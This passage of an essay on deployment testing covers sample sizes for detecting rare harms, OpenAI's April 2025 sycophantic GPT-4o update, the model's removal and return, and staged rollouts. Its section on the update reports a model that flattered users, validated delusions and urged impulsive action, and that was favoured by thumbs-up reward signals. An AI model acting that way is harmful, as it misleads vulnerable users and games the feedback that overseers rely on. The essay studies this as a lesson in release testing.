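If n conversations show no harm, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of harm is about 3/n. At a rate of ln(20)/n, which is roughly 3/n, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no harm in n conversations. After 1,000 conversations without harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 conversations without harm.

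Even a rare harm can affect many people when a product is widely used. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in April 2025, so a harm affecting 1 in 100,000 of them each week would affect 5,000 people.

Most harms already happen occasionally, so the company has to find out whether they have become more common. If the rate is p₁ with the old version and p₂ with the new one, the number of conversations needed in each group is approximately

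$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise.

| Rate with the old version | Rate with the new version | Conversations needed in each group | Expected cases, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 | 5 in 100 | 590 | 12 and 29 |
| 2 in 100 | 2.2 in 100 | 81,000 | 1,610 and 1,780 |
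| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 | 24 and 47 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 2.35 million | 24 and 47 |

Detecting a doubling takes about 70 cases in total, however rare the harm is. The 2.35 million conversations are needed to collect that many cases.

Real tests usually need more conversations than the formula gives. The formula assumes that somebody recognises every case, so if the company hears about only one in five, it needs five times as many conversations. It also assumes that conversations are independent, but one confused user may have the same problem ten times. The company should therefore randomly assign users, rather than individual conversations, to the versions and allow for repeated conversations with the same user in its calculations.

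A company with too few users to measure a harm directly can count a more common event that tends to come before it. For example, few users lose an archive, but many more may cancel a deletion at the last moment, so a rise in cancellations would show up much sooner. This works only if the two are connected. If a harm is irreversible and too rare to measure, the company can't show that removing the restatement is safe for requests that could cause it.

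### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A larger sample doesn't help if a company measures the wrong thing. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this version passed the company's checks. It generally did well in tests of its abilities and behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. No check before release specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had reacted well.

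A New York Times investigation, republished by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, adds that users preferred this version and were more likely to return to it daily. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of the investigation, the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI gives a milder account, saying that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style.

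People often like being agreed with, so sycophancy pushed up the same numbers that OpenAI was using to judge the GPT-4o update. More users in the trial would probably have made the company more confident in the wrong decision. In its first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

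The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI was not testing for this effect, and the importance of the old balance of rewards became clear only after the update disturbed it. The limit on sycophancy came from reward signals rather than an inherited convention, but a developer who removes an inherited convention could lose an untested function in the same way.

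By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Going back could undo only what the update had changed, and The Decoder notes that the restored version had problems with sycophancy too.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes complaints from users who had lost workflows that depended on the old model. Others felt they had lost a companion, and one wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. That Sunday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the model would return and called its sudden removal a mistake. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default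 for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that he promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports that Altman still considered GPT-5 better in most ways but admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities. Roytburg's (2025) *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* attributes the backlash to the new model's colder manner. The users who objected considered GPT-4o's manner useful but had trouble saying exactly what it consisted of. There is no evidence about how much of it came from earlier assistants.

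The protests showed how much people depended on the model, but not that it was good for them. The same warmth might comfort a lonely person or encourage someone's delusion. Protests are also an unreliable sign of harm, because people complain only about losses they notice. Users of the invented assistant would not ask for the restatement back if they had never realised that it was preventing their mistakes.

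OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models offered more warmth and more control over style. But OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back only for paying customers, so a percentage of all users understates its popularity among those who could choose it. Given the size of ChatGPT's audience, 0.1% could also mean several hundred thousand people. Some users tried to build their own substitutes (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). Lai, a researcher who studied the protests, recommends planning for a model's retirement, for example by offering optional access to the old version (The Decoder, *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*).

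Outside developers could keep using GPT-4o in their own software, but that is ending too. In October 2026, OpenAI gave them three months' notice that it would shut down two remaining versions on 14 January 2027. Customized copies made from these versions will stop working at the same time. A company that builds its assistant on another company's model can therefore lose the version it planned to return to, even if it has saved all its own instructions and data.

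### Releasing the change in stages

Both GPT-4o changes reached very many people within days. The invented company could instead give its new version to a small share of users first. Suppose it handles 20,000 bookings a week, of which 2% are normally wrong. The table shows how long it would take to collect enough bookings for an 80% chance of detecting increases of different sizes in the error rate.

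| Wrong bookings with the new version | New version for 5% of users | New version for 50% of users |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 days | Under a day |
| 3% | 17 days | 3 days |
| 2.2% | 44 weeks | 8 weeks |

The small group is meant to catch serious problems before they affect many users. If the error rate rose to 5%, the company could probably detect it after about 13 extra wrong bookings, whereas giving everyone the new version for the same three days would cause about 250. But a small group is nearly useless for detecting a slight increase, so once the company has ruled out serious harm, it should move to an even split and stay there long enough to look for smaller effects.

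These times cover only collecting the bookings. If users typically book three weeks ahead, nobody will notice many of the mistakes until three weeks later, when someone turns up on the wrong day. The company has to wait for the booked dates to pass before it counts the errors. It could also leave 1% of users on the old version for several months after the full release, because otherwise it would have trouble telling a slow effect of the change from a seasonal rise in mistakes.

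The company should choose its measures in advance, as in an ablation, and write down what would make it stop the release. Wrong bookings, cancelled actions and calls to the support desk are better measures than ratings, which users give before they know whether the booking was right. Someone should also read a random sample of complaints, because a new kind of problem won't have a category yet. If the company tracks 50 measures, two or three will probably look worse by chance unless it controls false discoveries, much as Pope and colleagues do.

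The stopping rule must also set how often the company will check the data. If it checks five times and uses a 5% threshold each time, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%. A 1% threshold at each check keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 5%. That may be too strict here, because a false alarm only delays the release, while a missed problem harms users. The company could reasonably pause on weaker evidence than it would need to declare the new version harmful. For something like a lost archive, it should pause after a single case that the missing restatement might explain.

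People's impressions should count too. After the April update, OpenAI said it would block a release over concerns about behaviour even when the metrics looked good. Under such a rule, a tester who felt that something was slightly off could have delayed the sycophantic version while someone wrote a test for what was bothering them. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even subtle changes.

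Before the first stage, the company should practise restoring the old version and time how long it takes. Restoring it won't correct the bookings the new version has already got wrong, so the company also needs a log of every action the new version took. Forethought suggests deploying an alternative behaviour alongside the existing one in limited settings, which would also let people get used to it gradually. Once people are used to the new version, or other software relies on its shorter replies, going back could itself do harm, so the company should do that in stages too.
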